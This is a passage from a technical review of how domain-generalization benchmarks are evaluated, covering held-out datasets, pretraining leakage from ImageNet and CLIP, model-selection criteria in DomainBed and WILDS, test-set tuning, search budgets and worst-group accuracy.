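Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier that recognises the source by its formatting can therefore label every prompt in these datasets correctly without judging the content. A second classifier identified the source dataset from the activations with 89.1% accuracy. Single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap in accuracy, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes. Fomin also does not claim that recognisable sources cause the gap. When he deleted the 14 features that depended most on particular datasets from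 a related classifier, AUC changed by only 0.1 points. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

Pooling may account for some of the AUC gap. AUC can't be computed for a dataset with only one class, so Fomin combined the scores of 17 classifiers, each trained on different data. Their scores may not share a scale, and a mismatch lowers the pooled AUC even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. Accuracy also fell on individual datasets, so pooling is not the only problem.

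Even a whole dataset may be too small a unit to hold out. Exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts, made up 10.5% of the collection, and when one copy is held out, a copy in another dataset stays in training. Fomin also held out whole categories of prompt, which lowered overall accuracy by a further 2.6 points. For one category, made up of two similar datasets, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. When he held out only one of the two, the other stayed in training and raised accuracy.

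### One test hospital

Fomin's average is taken over 17 held-out datasets, while Camelyon17, the tumour task in WILDS, has one test hospital. ERM averaged 70.3% there over ten training runs with different random seeds. The standard deviation across runs was 6.4 points, so the standard error of the mean is 6.4 / √10 = 2.0 points.

Both figures describe results from retraining the network and testing it again at the same hospital, not how accuracy varies between hospitals. ERM scored 14.6 points higher at the validation hospital, the only other unseen hospital in the benchmark. Neither hospital was picked at random, since the designers used the validation hospital to decide when to stop training and chose the test hospital for its unusual slides.

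The order of methods differs between the two hospitals as well:

| Method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9% ± 3.1 | 70.3% ± 6.4 |
| Group DRO | 85.5% ± 2.2 | 68.4% ± 7.3 |
| IRM | 86.2% ± 1.4 | 64.2% ± 8.1 |
| CORAL | 86.2% ± 1.4 | 59.5% ± 7.7 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs. ERM came last at the validation hospital and first at the test hospital. The differences at the validation hospital are small enough to be chance, but CORAL scored 10.8 points below ERM at the test hospital, which is too large a gap to be chance. This is good evidence that CORAL does worse than ERM at that hospital, but weak evidence about how the two would compare at a sixth hospital.

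A simple calculation separates the two kinds of variation. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of accuracy between hospitals and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation between runs at one hospital. If a benchmark draws $D$ test hospitals at random and uses $R$ separate runs for each, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{DR}}$$

If $\sigma_r$ is 6.4 points and $\sigma_b$ is, for illustration, 10 points, ten runs on one hospital give a standard error of 10.2 points. A thousand runs would only reduce it to 10.0, whereas ten runs split evenly across five hospitals would reduce it to 4.9. More image patches from the same hospital would not help much. The test set already has 85,054 patches, but they come from only ten slides.

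Testing on more domains shows how much accuracy can vary between them. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) trains a detector for one kind of failure in vision-language models. When each of ten domains was held out of training in turn, the detector's accuracy on the held-out domain ranged from 73.4% to 95.5%, with three medical domains at 77.1% or below. A benchmark that tested on only one of these domains could have produced a score at either end of that range.

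The choice of test units matters even when there are many of them. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) examined networks that detect facial muscle movements. They divided people at random into three parts, keeping each person's data in a single part, and repeated this with four different divisions. Reassigning people moved the F1 score by ±0.065 on average (a 95% margin) and could change the ranking of models. Published improvements on such tasks are often only 0.01 to 0.02.

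That margin probably overstates the doubt about a published result. It averages the margins for single movements in single parts, whereas a published score averages 12 movements over three parts and should vary less. Much of the same random variation also affects any two methods tested on the same division. Hinduja and colleagues recommend leaving out whole datasets, of which they use five, because this involves no random assignment of people. The result is still uncertain, since a different five datasets could give a different answer.

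### Unseen by the pretrained network

So far, "unseen" has meant absent from the benchmark's training set. Most image classifiers start from a network already trained on other data, often ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. If the held-out domain consists of ordinary photographs, that network was trained on many similar images.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, tested whether this affects scores. They trained a network pretrained on ImageNet on the benchmark's training domains in two ways. Linear probing trains only the last layer, while fine-tuning trains all of them. If success in the test domain came mainly from the training domains, fine-tuning should score higher, since it learns more from them. The table gives their results beside the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how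 much each test domain differs from ImageNet. A lower FID means they are more alike.

| Test domain | FID from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, photos | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| OfficeHome, art | 62 | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| OfficeHome, product images | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
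| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning in the three domains closest to ImageNet and lost badly in the most distant ones. Yu and colleagues interpret this as leakage of information about the test domain. But, as they acknowledge, fine-tuning can also lose because it damages good general features, so the comparison alone does not prove leakage. Under either explanation, the scores in the closest domains depend more on ImageNet than on the benchmark's own training data.

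They propose two remedies. The first is to start training from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without their labels. With one self-supervised network, fine-tuning beat linear probing on OfficeHome by 57.3% to 43.4%. The network was still trained on ImageNet's photographs, so this reduces the leakage but doesn't rule it out. Training from random weights would rule it out, but most of the usual datasets are too small for that. The second remedy is to test each trained model on several held-out domains, which makes it harder to tune the model to any one of them.

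The ranking of ten algorithms changed under the new rules. With the same type of network as before, RSC rose from seventh place to second, while Fishr fell from third to eighth and SagNet from fourth to ninth. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, stayed first. The old ranking correlated at 0.26 with the ranking of networks trained from scratch, compared with 0.58 and 0.60 for the two new rankings.

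These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only ten algorithms. In the second new ranking, which uses a different type of network, second and seventh place are only 0.4 points apart. The new rules also changed both the number of test domains and the pretraining, so it is unclear how much each contributed. SWAD's lead is the most robust result because it held after every change.

### CLIP and the contents of the web

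CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with captions by training on hundreds of millions of pairs from the web. It can classify a picture without further training by picking the class name that fits best, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The web is full of photographs, cartoons, sketches and clip art, which are styles that PACS and OfficeHome hold out.

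Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, measured how unfamiliar the domains of standard benchmarks are relative to each other. Domains from the same benchmark clustered together, so holding one out leaves similar domains in the training set. To find harder tests, they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, each scored for its distance from ImageNet. Fine-tuning helped less as distance increased (a correlation of −0.76), and it hurt performance on the most distant datasets.

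The distance score averages an image part and a class-name part. The correlation with the benefit of fine-tuning was −0.10 for the image part alone and −0.61 for the class-name part. The result therefore reflects unfamiliar categories more than unfamiliar-looking pictures. Distance from ImageNet is also not the same as distance from CLIP's training data.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested the effect of pretraining directly by controlling the training data. They trained one CLIP model from scratch on 57 million natural photographs from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, and another on a random sample of the same size that also included renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art and the like). On test sets containing only renditions, the photograph model scored 17.8% and the comparison model 39.6%. The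 photograph model scored slightly higher on photographs, 39.7% against 37.0%, so it was not worse overall.

This corrects an earlier finding. Some of the same researchers had previously removed near-copies of test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, which seemed to show that its performance didn't depend on having seen similar images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that at least 6.4% of that cleaned collection, around 11 million images, still consisted of renditions, so removing the near-copies had not removed the test images' style from the training data.

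Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model without a given domain. Son and colleagues instead tried to make CLIP forget one, using DomainNet, a set of images in six styles. Accuracy on DomainNet's clip art fell from 64.3% to 53.0%, and on its quick doodles from 12.1% to 0.3%. Average accuracy on 33 other datasets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%. Forgetting was incomplete and damaged other knowledge, so it is a rough substitute for never having seen the domain.

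### Undisclosed data and training cutoffs

If a developer does not disclose the pretraining data, a benchmark cannot establish that a test domain was unseen. It can still measure what training on the benchmark added, by comparing the final model with the pretrained one. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito et al., 2024) reports this comparison on five DomainBed datasets. A version of CLIP averaged 71.5% with no further training. Fine-tuning it with ERM lowered the average to 65.5%, while the best method, CLIPood, raised it by 6.6 points to 78.1%.

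A designer can also use the pretrained model to find examples that it learned poorly. Teterwak and colleagues measured how closely CLIP matched each test image to its correct label before fine-tuning, then divided the images at a threshold. CLIPood scored 84.7% on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the others. The poorly matched images are harder in general, since even a network trained on labelled data from the test domain fell from 91.0% to 75.8% on them. A poor match also does not show that an image was missing from pretraining, because often the object is just small in a busy scene. Another pretrained model would divide the images differently, so scores for two models would come from different test sets.

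An audit can measure overlap between training and test data when part of the training data is public. *MindVLM* (2026) describes a system that uses recordings of brain activity to caption the pictures people are looking at. One version uses LLaVA, a vision-language model with a public list of tuning images. That list contained 232 of the 1,000 test images. This version scored lower on those 232 than on the rest, so the overlap did not visibly inflate the result, though those images may have been harder to caption. The same check is impossible for CLIP's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

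A model cannot have memorised test data collected after its training cutoff, provided that the stated cutoff is correct, the developer has not updated the model since, and the data are not old material that someone has reposted. But the new data may still come from a domain the model was trained on, such as sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test newly collected images, but their results suggest that CLIP would still do well on new images in a familiar style. Its accuracy stayed high when near-copies of the test images were removed from the training data, and fell by more than half when the whole style was removed. Similarly, slides from a hospital that opened last month may look like slides the model has already seen if the laboratory uses a common stain and scanner.

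Such data can show that a benchmark tests new examples, but a claim that it tests a new domain needs separate evidence that the conditions are new too. The collection date also cannot rule out memorisation by newer models whose training data extend past it.

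## Model selection: which data may choose the final model

Researchers usually train many networks with different hyperparameters, save checkpoints (copies of a network at successive stages of training) and then choose one of the results. In ordinary testing, they choose the network that does best on a validation set, which comes from the same distribution as the test set but shares no examples with it. That network will then do about as well on the test set, apart from sampling error.

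Under distribution shift, there is no suitable data for choosing the final model. Validation examples from the training domains are plentiful, but using them can favour a network that fails in the test domain. Labelled examples from the test domain would identify the right network, but a hospital that has just bought a tumour detector may have none. If a benchmark provides such examples, it also no longer tests on an unseen domain.

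### Three selection criteria

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built three criteria into DomainBed. Researchers had often used them before, but had rarely distinguished between them.

1. Training-domain validation sets aside part of each training domain, pools these parts and picks the network with the highest accuracy on the pool. It relies on training and test examples having similar distributions.
2. Leave-one-domain-out validation compares hyperparameter settings. For each setting, the researcher trains one network per training domain, leaving that domain out, and tests the network on it. The setting with the best average then goes into a final training run on all the training domains. This relies on training and test domains being draws from the same population of domains.
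3. Oracle selection picks the network with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the test domain.

DomainBed limits oracle selection to 20 queries per algorithm, one at the end of training for each hyperparameter setting. Without a limit, a team could train on the test domain. Even with the limit, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark.

On the hard split of Colored MNIST, which holds out the 10% domain, training-domain validation prefers the colour model to the shape model by 85% to 75%. Leave-one-domain-out validation makes the same mistake. A colour rule learned in the 90% domain is right 80% of the time in the 80% domain, and one learned in the 80% domain is right 90% of the time in the other, which again averages 85%. Only the oracle prefers shape. DomainBed's measurements agree:

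| Held-out domain | Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ERM | 72.7% | 46.0% | 72.3% |
| 90% | IRM | 72.0% | 49.3% | 72.7% |
| 80% | ERM | 73.2% | 46.6% | 73.1% |
| 80% | IRM | 73.2% | 49.5% | 72.8% |
| 10% | ERM | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 10% | IRM | 10.1% | 10.0% | 65.2% |

Averaged over the three splits, ERM and IRM score about the same under training-domain validation (52.0% and 51.8%), but IRM leads by 11.7 points under the oracle. The oracle can choose only among the networks the search produced, so its 65.2% shows that some IRM settings learn shape and that ERM's settings mostly do not. The 10.1% shows that data from the training domains could not identify those IRM settings.

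Leave-one-domain-out validation probably scores low on the two easy splits because only two training domains are available, so each trial network trains on just one. When the 80% domain is held out, a network trained on the 90% domain learns to follow colour and is right 10% of the time in the 10% domain. A network trained on the 10% domain learns the opposite rule and does equally badly in the 90% domain. A setting that lets the networks learn well therefore averages 10%, while one that leaves them learning nothing averages 50% and is selected. That would explain why so many of the final networks score close to 50%.

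### What DomainBed found

The first version of DomainBed, from July 2020, applied the three criteria to nine algorithms and seven datasets: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST (digits turned by various angles), PACS, VLCS (photographs from four collections), OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. For each algorithm and held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

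| Criterion | ERM, average of seven datasets | Best other algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | CORAL, 67.2% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | MMD, 64.7% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | MMD, 69.4% |

Averaged over all the datasets, no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any criterion, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported the same for the fourteen algorithms in the version they published in 2021. ERM's average varied by 5.1 points across criteria. Gains over ERM were sometimes larger on a single dataset. On VLCS, for instance, DANN beat ERM by 2.3 points under the oracle.

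ERM also beat the best previously published averages on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). They suspected that this was due to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, and acknowledged that competing methods might improve as much with the same changes. Some later methods have beaten ERM by far more than a point, as CLIPood did in the comparison by Teterwak and colleagues.

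### Is an algorithm incomplete without a selection rule?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that the rule for selecting a model is part of a domain-generalization algorithm. Choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, because they too must be set from data. Solving it requires an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains, and such assumptions distinguish one algorithm from another. An algorithm without a selection rule is therefore incomplete. They recommend that researchers specify a rule for every algorithm, label oracle results as such, and never compare those results with baselines tuned without an oracle.

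If each algorithm uses its own selection rule, readers cannot tell whether the training method or the rule caused a difference in results. DomainBed avoids this by reporting results for every algorithm under all three selection criteria. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also accept that an incomplete algorithm can be a useful step in research, and they consider oracle results acceptable for such algorithms.

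Another objection is that oracle selection is closer to real practice. *Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without first checking it on at least a little data from its new setting. The paper reports oracle results in its main text and training-domain validation results in an appendix. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also uses oracle selection.

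It is reasonable to assume that some labelled data from the new setting are available, but anyone who has them can also train on them. A single training slide from the test hospital recovered about half of the accuracy that the tumour detector had lost there. If a benchmark allows labelled target data for selection, the fair baseline is ERM trained on the same data. Such a benchmark measures how well methods use a few target labels, which is worth measuring but is not domain generalization.

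### Validating across domains or across examples

DomainBed's results favoured validation on new examples from familiar domains over validation on whole domains left out of training. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argued for the opposite. Their case starts from a bound on a model's expected loss in a new domain. For $n$ training domains with $m$ examples each, and losses between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$:

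$$L_{\text{new}} \le L_{\text{train}} + 2R_{mn} + 2R_n + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$R$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available models can fit random noise. The terms with $mn$ shrink with more examples, but the terms with $n$ shrink only with more domains. A model for new domains should therefore be simpler than a model for new examples from known domains. Validation on known domains will tend to favor a model that is too complex for new ones.

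The bound is useful only as a guide to this direction. With three training domains and $\delta = 0.05$, its last term alone is 2.35, although no loss can exceed 1. With 243 domains, that term falls to 0.26.

To test the idea, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the output of a fixed pretrained network. These classifiers have a single setting that controls complexity, so a search can cover its whole range.

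| Dataset | Chosen across domains | Chosen across examples |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 45.4% | 38.8% |
| PACS | 74.3% | 70.6% |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | 97.2% | 95.3% |
| OfficeHome | 73.6% | 73.1% |
| VLCS | 80.4% | 80.5% |

Validation across domains chose simpler models and performed better or about equally well in every case. Li and colleagues call this result decisive. They attribute DomainBed's opposite finding to its hyperparameter search, arguing that 20 settings and three repetitions are too few to tune a deep network reliably.

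The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because most of DomainBed's evidence against leave-one-domain-out validation comes from Colored MNIST. For ERM, the gap between the two criteria is 3.2 points over seven datasets but 0.8 points without Colored MNIST. Each trial network on Colored MNIST had only one training domain.

More recent evidence from deep networks is inconclusive. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, used VLCS and OfficeHome to design a combined rule. It shortlists the best 16 of 64 hyperparameter settings by training-domain validation, then selects the one with the best leave-one-domain-out score, defined as mean accuracy minus the standard deviation between domains. Zaveri then fixed the rule and tested it on Terra Incognita and SVIRO, two datasets on which Li and colleagues had found clear gains.

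Over 14 held-out domains, the combined rule beat plain training-domain validation by 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. As intended, all 14 of its choices had a better leave-one-domain-out score than the settings they replaced, but in the test domain only five did better and nine did worse. A possible reason is that each trial network trains on one domain fewer than the final network, so the two can have different best settings.

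This did not test the rule that Li and colleagues recommend, which uses the plain average and no shortlist. Zaveri did test that rule on VLCS and OfficeHome, where the settings it chose averaged 2.1 points below the best of the 64, compared with 0.9 points for training-domain validation. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026), validation on a held-out training domain also did not select settings that had higher test accuracy. The advantage Li and colleagues found is therefore well supported for linear models with one setting to tune, but not for deep networks with many.

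If unlabelled test inputs are available, a third approach is to reweight the validation data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies the loss on each validation example by how much more common such inputs are in the test distribution than in the validation distribution. Under pure covariate shift, this gives an unbiased estimate of test error once the sample is large enough.

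Reweighting can make matters worse under other shifts. Suppose the validation data come from Colored MNIST's 90% domain and the test data from the 10% domain. Images in which shape and colour disagree are more common in the test data, so they get more weight. But in the validation data, colour predicts the label correctly on 75% of those images. After reweighting, the estimated accuracy is 81% for the colour model and 46% for the shape model, so colour's lead grows from 15 points to 35.

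### A separate OOD validation set

WILDS reserves some domains for validation only. In its wildlife dataset, the training data come from 243 cameras, the validation data from 32 others and the test data from another 48. Competitors choose hyperparameters and checkpoints on the validation cameras and, under the guidelines, use the test cameras only for the final evaluation. This method takes one training run per hyperparameter setting, whereas leave-one-domain-out validation takes one per training domain for each setting. The drawback is that the 14,961 labelled photographs from the validation cameras are not used for training.

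For their baseline models, Koh and colleagues found that validating on unseen domains gave test performance as good as or better than validating on familiar ones. They note that this conflicts with DomainBed's findings and suggest the reason may be that WILDS datasets have many more domains, while DomainBed's datasets have only a few, which differ greatly from each other. When cameras are assigned to splits at random, performance on 32 unseen cameras should give a fair idea of performance on 48 others. A single validation hospital is less reliable, as the reversed ranking of methods on the tumour task showed.

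However, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, reported a weak link between validation and test scores even on the wildlife dataset. From the same training runs, they chose one set of checkpoints by validation accuracy and another by validation F1, averaged over species. The first set had higher validation accuracy (66.6% versus 64.1%) but slightly lower test accuracy (68.6% versus 69.0%). This comparison covers only two sets of checkpoints from three runs, so it suggests a problem but doesn't measure the correlation. It does show that a benchmark's designer has to specify the selection metric as well as the data.

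A model's failure can also be much milder on the validation domains than on the test domains. On the satellite dataset, Koh and colleagues measured ERM's worst-region accuracy at 48.9% on the validation years and 32.3% on the later test years. Accuracy on African images declines much less in the validation set than in the test set, so the validation set offers little help in choosing a model that avoids the later decline.

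### When every method is tuned on the test set

If validation data are such a poor guide, a benchmark could let every method tune on the test set and compare the results. Researchers generally regard this as cheating. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures how much harm it does on ordinary benchmarks, using two image-based classification tasks (CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, which turns digits into one-dimensional signals) and three language tasks, with eight network architectures for each.

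They ran each architecture 30 times, with a new data split and 30 random hyperparameter settings each time, and trained 36,000 models in total. From the 30 models in each run, they chose one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, then compared the two on the test set.

Tuning on the test set instead of validation data raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on the language tasks. In 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and task, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. When all eight architectures were tuned on the test set, the ranking by average accuracy stayed the same on three of the five tasks. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent architectures with nearly equal scores swapped places, but the top-ranked architecture stayed the same. When only one architecture at a time was tuned on the test set and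 its rivals on validation data, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of the 40 combinations.

These rankings average over 30 runs, and single runs were less stable. When all architectures were tuned on the test set, between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of architectures changed order in a typical run, depending on the task. More pairs changed order between two runs that both used validation data.

Fregonara and colleagues' reassuring finding that tuning on the test set helped all architectures by similar amounts does not carry over to shifted test sets. They drew validation and test data from the same distribution, so a model's two scores differed only by sampling error, and tuning on the test set could exploit only that error. Under distribution shift, a model's true accuracy also differs between the two sets, by an amount that depends on the algorithm and its settings. On Colored MNIST, switching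 from training-domain validation to the oracle raised ERM's average by 6.5 points and IRM's by 18.4.

The same happens on real photographs, though less dramatically. On Terra Incognita, the oracle raised ERM from 47.2% to 52.7% and IRM from 47.9% to 50.9%, so IRM went from slightly ahead of ERM to 1.8 points behind. Fregonara and colleagues checked their CIFAR-10 models on a newer set of 2,000 similar images, where the models chosen on validation data and on test data scored about the same. But the shift was mild at most, and they did not test whether tuning on the new images would change the ranking of architectures. The warning about one-sided tuning still applies under shift, and is more serious there. On Colored MNIST, IRM with an oracle beats ERM without one by 18.2 points, and 6.5 of those points come from denying ERM the oracle.

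### Unequal search budgets

Methods that use the same data for selection can still differ in how many settings they try. Suppose the test scores of a method's possible settings follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that validation scores, also normal, correlate with them at $\rho$. If a researcher tries $k$ random settings and keeps the one with the best validation score, its expected test score is

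$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\,e_k$$

where $e_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 1.16 for five draws and 1.87 for twenty.

Suppose two identical methods have $\sigma = 2$ points, and we try five settings of one and twenty of the other. With oracle selection ($\rho$ close to 1), the second method wins by 1.4 points on average, which is more than any algorithm's average lead over ERM in DomainBed. It wins 80% of the time, because each of the 25 settings is equally likely to be the best and 20 of them belong to that method. If validation and test scores have a correlation of only 0.5, the expected lead falls to 0.7 points.

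Tuning can make a method look better than it is, as happened on the satellite dataset. Fish, a specialised method, had a worst-region accuracy of 34.6%, compared with 32.3% for the official ERM baseline. Irie and colleagues then reduced ERM's batch size (the number of images per training step) from 64 to 20, tripled its learning rate and checked for a better checkpoint every 200 steps instead of every 1,000. This raised ERM's accuracy to 34.8%. The standard deviation between ERM's runs was 1.5 points, so the two methods are tied and Fish's apparent lead is gone. Fish might also improve with the same tuning, which it did not receive in this comparison.

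Unequal tuning can also favour the baseline. On the wildlife dataset, Koh and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and regularisation, then used the same model settings for ERM, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. They tuned the strength of the extra penalty in CORAL and IRM, but a learning rate that suits ERM may not suit a method with a different training objective.

Giving every method the same number of trials does not fully equalise the search either. In DomainBed, IRM has two hyperparameters that ERM lacks and DANN has at least five, so 20 random settings cover their options more thinly. Selection rules also differ in how much computation they need. In an earlier experiment, Zaveri allowed each of two rules 100 settings, but the rule based on leaving out domains needed three training runs per setting and the other needed only one. Despite the extra computation, the models chosen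 by leaving out domains scored 0.1 points lower on PACS and 0.3 points lower on product reviews under the main search method.

Search budgets also vary between papers that use the same software. *Moment Alignment* tried five settings per algorithm instead of DomainBed's recommended 20, for lack of time and computing resources. Its algorithms can be compared with each other because they all had the same number of trials, but comparing them with published 20-trial results would repeat the unequal search in the calculation above.

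## Worst-group reporting and other ways to summarise the score

Testing the chosen model produces an accuracy for each test domain, and a benchmark needs a rule for turning these into one score. Let $n_d$ be the number of test examples in domain $d$, $A_d$ the accuracy on them, $D$ the number of domains and $N$ the total number of examples. Four rules are common:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{d} \frac{n_d}{N}\, A_d \qquad\qquad A_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{d} A_d$$

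$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g} A_g \qquad\qquad A_{10\%} = A_{(\lceil 0.1 D \rceil)}$$

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across groups $g$. A group can be a whole domain or a smaller subset, such as toxic comments that mention a particular religion. The 10th percentile uses $A_{(k)}$, the $k$-th lowest accuracy among the domains.

Suppose a test set has 5,000 scans, 4,100 from one large hospital and 100 from each of nine small ones. A model is right on 95% of scans at the large hospital, and on 85, 85, 80, 80, 80, 75, 70, 70 and 50% at the nine small ones. With only ten hospitals, the 10th percentile of hospital accuracy is the same as the lowest accuracy, so the table gives the 20th percentile.

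| Summary | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 91.4% | What share of predictions will be right if the mix of scans stays the same? |
| Mean over domains | 77.0% | How accurate is the model at a typical hospital, large or small? |
| 20th percentile | 70.0% | What accuracy do at least four in five hospitals get? |
| Worst group | 50.0% | How low can accuracy fall if the mix of hospitals changes? |

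Accuracy on any mixture of non-overlapping groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot be lower than the worst-group accuracy.

WILDS uses different summaries because its datasets serve different users. On the wheat task, Koh and colleagues average over imaging sessions so that sessions with many images do not dominate. On the wildlife task, they average F1 over species, which gives rare animals as much weight as common ones. The code-completion score counts only class and method names, which programmers most often want completed. For the task that estimates wealth from satellite images, the score is the lower of two correlations, one for urban areas and one for rural areas. In new countries, standard training reached a correlation of 0.78 overall but only 0.45 on the lower of the two, because much of the overall correlation comes from distinguishing urban from rural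 areas. For Amazon reviews, the score is the 10th percentile of accuracy over 1,334 reviewers. Accuracy for single reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%, so a minimum would have depended on one unusual reviewer.

### The CivilComments case

CivilComments, the online-comment dataset in WILDS, has about 450,000 comments that crowdworkers rated as toxic or not. It records which, if any, of eight identities each comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Koh and colleagues split the comments that mention each identity by label, which makes 16 groups, and score a model by its lowest accuracy on any group. Without the split by label, a model could be equally accurate on comments about two identities even if it flagged harmless comments about one and missed toxic comments about the other.

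ERM scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on its worst group. Because about 89% of the comments are non-toxic, a program that never flags anything would score about 89% on average, only about 3 points below ERM, and 0% on its worst group.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) trains for the worst group directly. It looks for the model that minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

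$$\min_{f} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. During training, the algorithm gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high loss. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this fails if a large network can fit every training example, because the loss then vanishes in all groups and no longer identifies the worst one. With strong regularisation or early stopping, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points on three tasks.

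Koh and colleagues also tried CORAL, which penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's features, and IRM, which penalises features whose best classifier differs between domains. The table gives averages over five runs, with the standard deviation between runs after ±.

| Method | Groups used in training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 92.2% | 56.0% ± 3.6 |
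| Reweighting | Label | 89.8% | 69.2% ± 0.9 |
| Group DRO | Label | 90.2% | 69.1% ± 1.8 |
| Reweighting | Label and mention of Black identity | 89.2% | 66.2% ± 1.2 |
| CORAL | Label and mention of Black identity | 88.7% | 65.6% ± 1.3 |
| IRM | Label and mention of Black identity | 88.8% | 66.3% ± 2.1 |
| Group DRO | Label and mention of Black identity | 89.9% | 70.0% ± 2.0 |

CORAL and IRM beat ERM by about 10 points, but the gain comes from how their code sampled the training data rather than from their penalties, which are meant to encourage features that work across domains. The code for both methods drew equally from the four training groups, so the network trained on minority examples more often. Reweighting, which uses the same sampling without a penalty, scored 66.2%, so the CORAL and IRM penalties changed the score by −0.6 and +0.1 points. The hyperparameter search had also picked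 the weakest available penalty for both methods. The gain was accidental, and it is unusually well documented because Koh and colleagues traced the cause themselves.

In the same table, Group DRO's 70.0% is 3.8 points higher than reweighting with the same four groups, a gap of about four standard errors. But it is 0.8 points higher than reweighting by label alone, which uses no information about identities, and that gap is less than one standard error.

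### Simple rebalancing and later results

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested rebalancing on four datasets. They ran each method with 50 random hyperparameter settings, five times per setting. In Waterbirds, birds are pasted onto photographs of water or land, usually the one that matches their habitat. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men in the training photographs. In MultiNLI, a model predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are more common in contradictions.

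| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting classes | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images, this leaves 224 of 4,795 training images, yet the result is the best in its column. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a theoretical reason by proving that, for a linear classifier, discarding data this way can reduce worst-group error when the features have heavy-tailed distributions.

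MultiNLI is the exception, with Group DRO 8.4 points ahead of the next method. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words are too weak a cue to justify fully balancing the data on them, since only about 7% of sentence pairs contain one. Losing data to subsampling cannot be the whole explanation, because subsampling keeps a similar share of Waterbirds (4.7%) and MultiNLI (4.4%).

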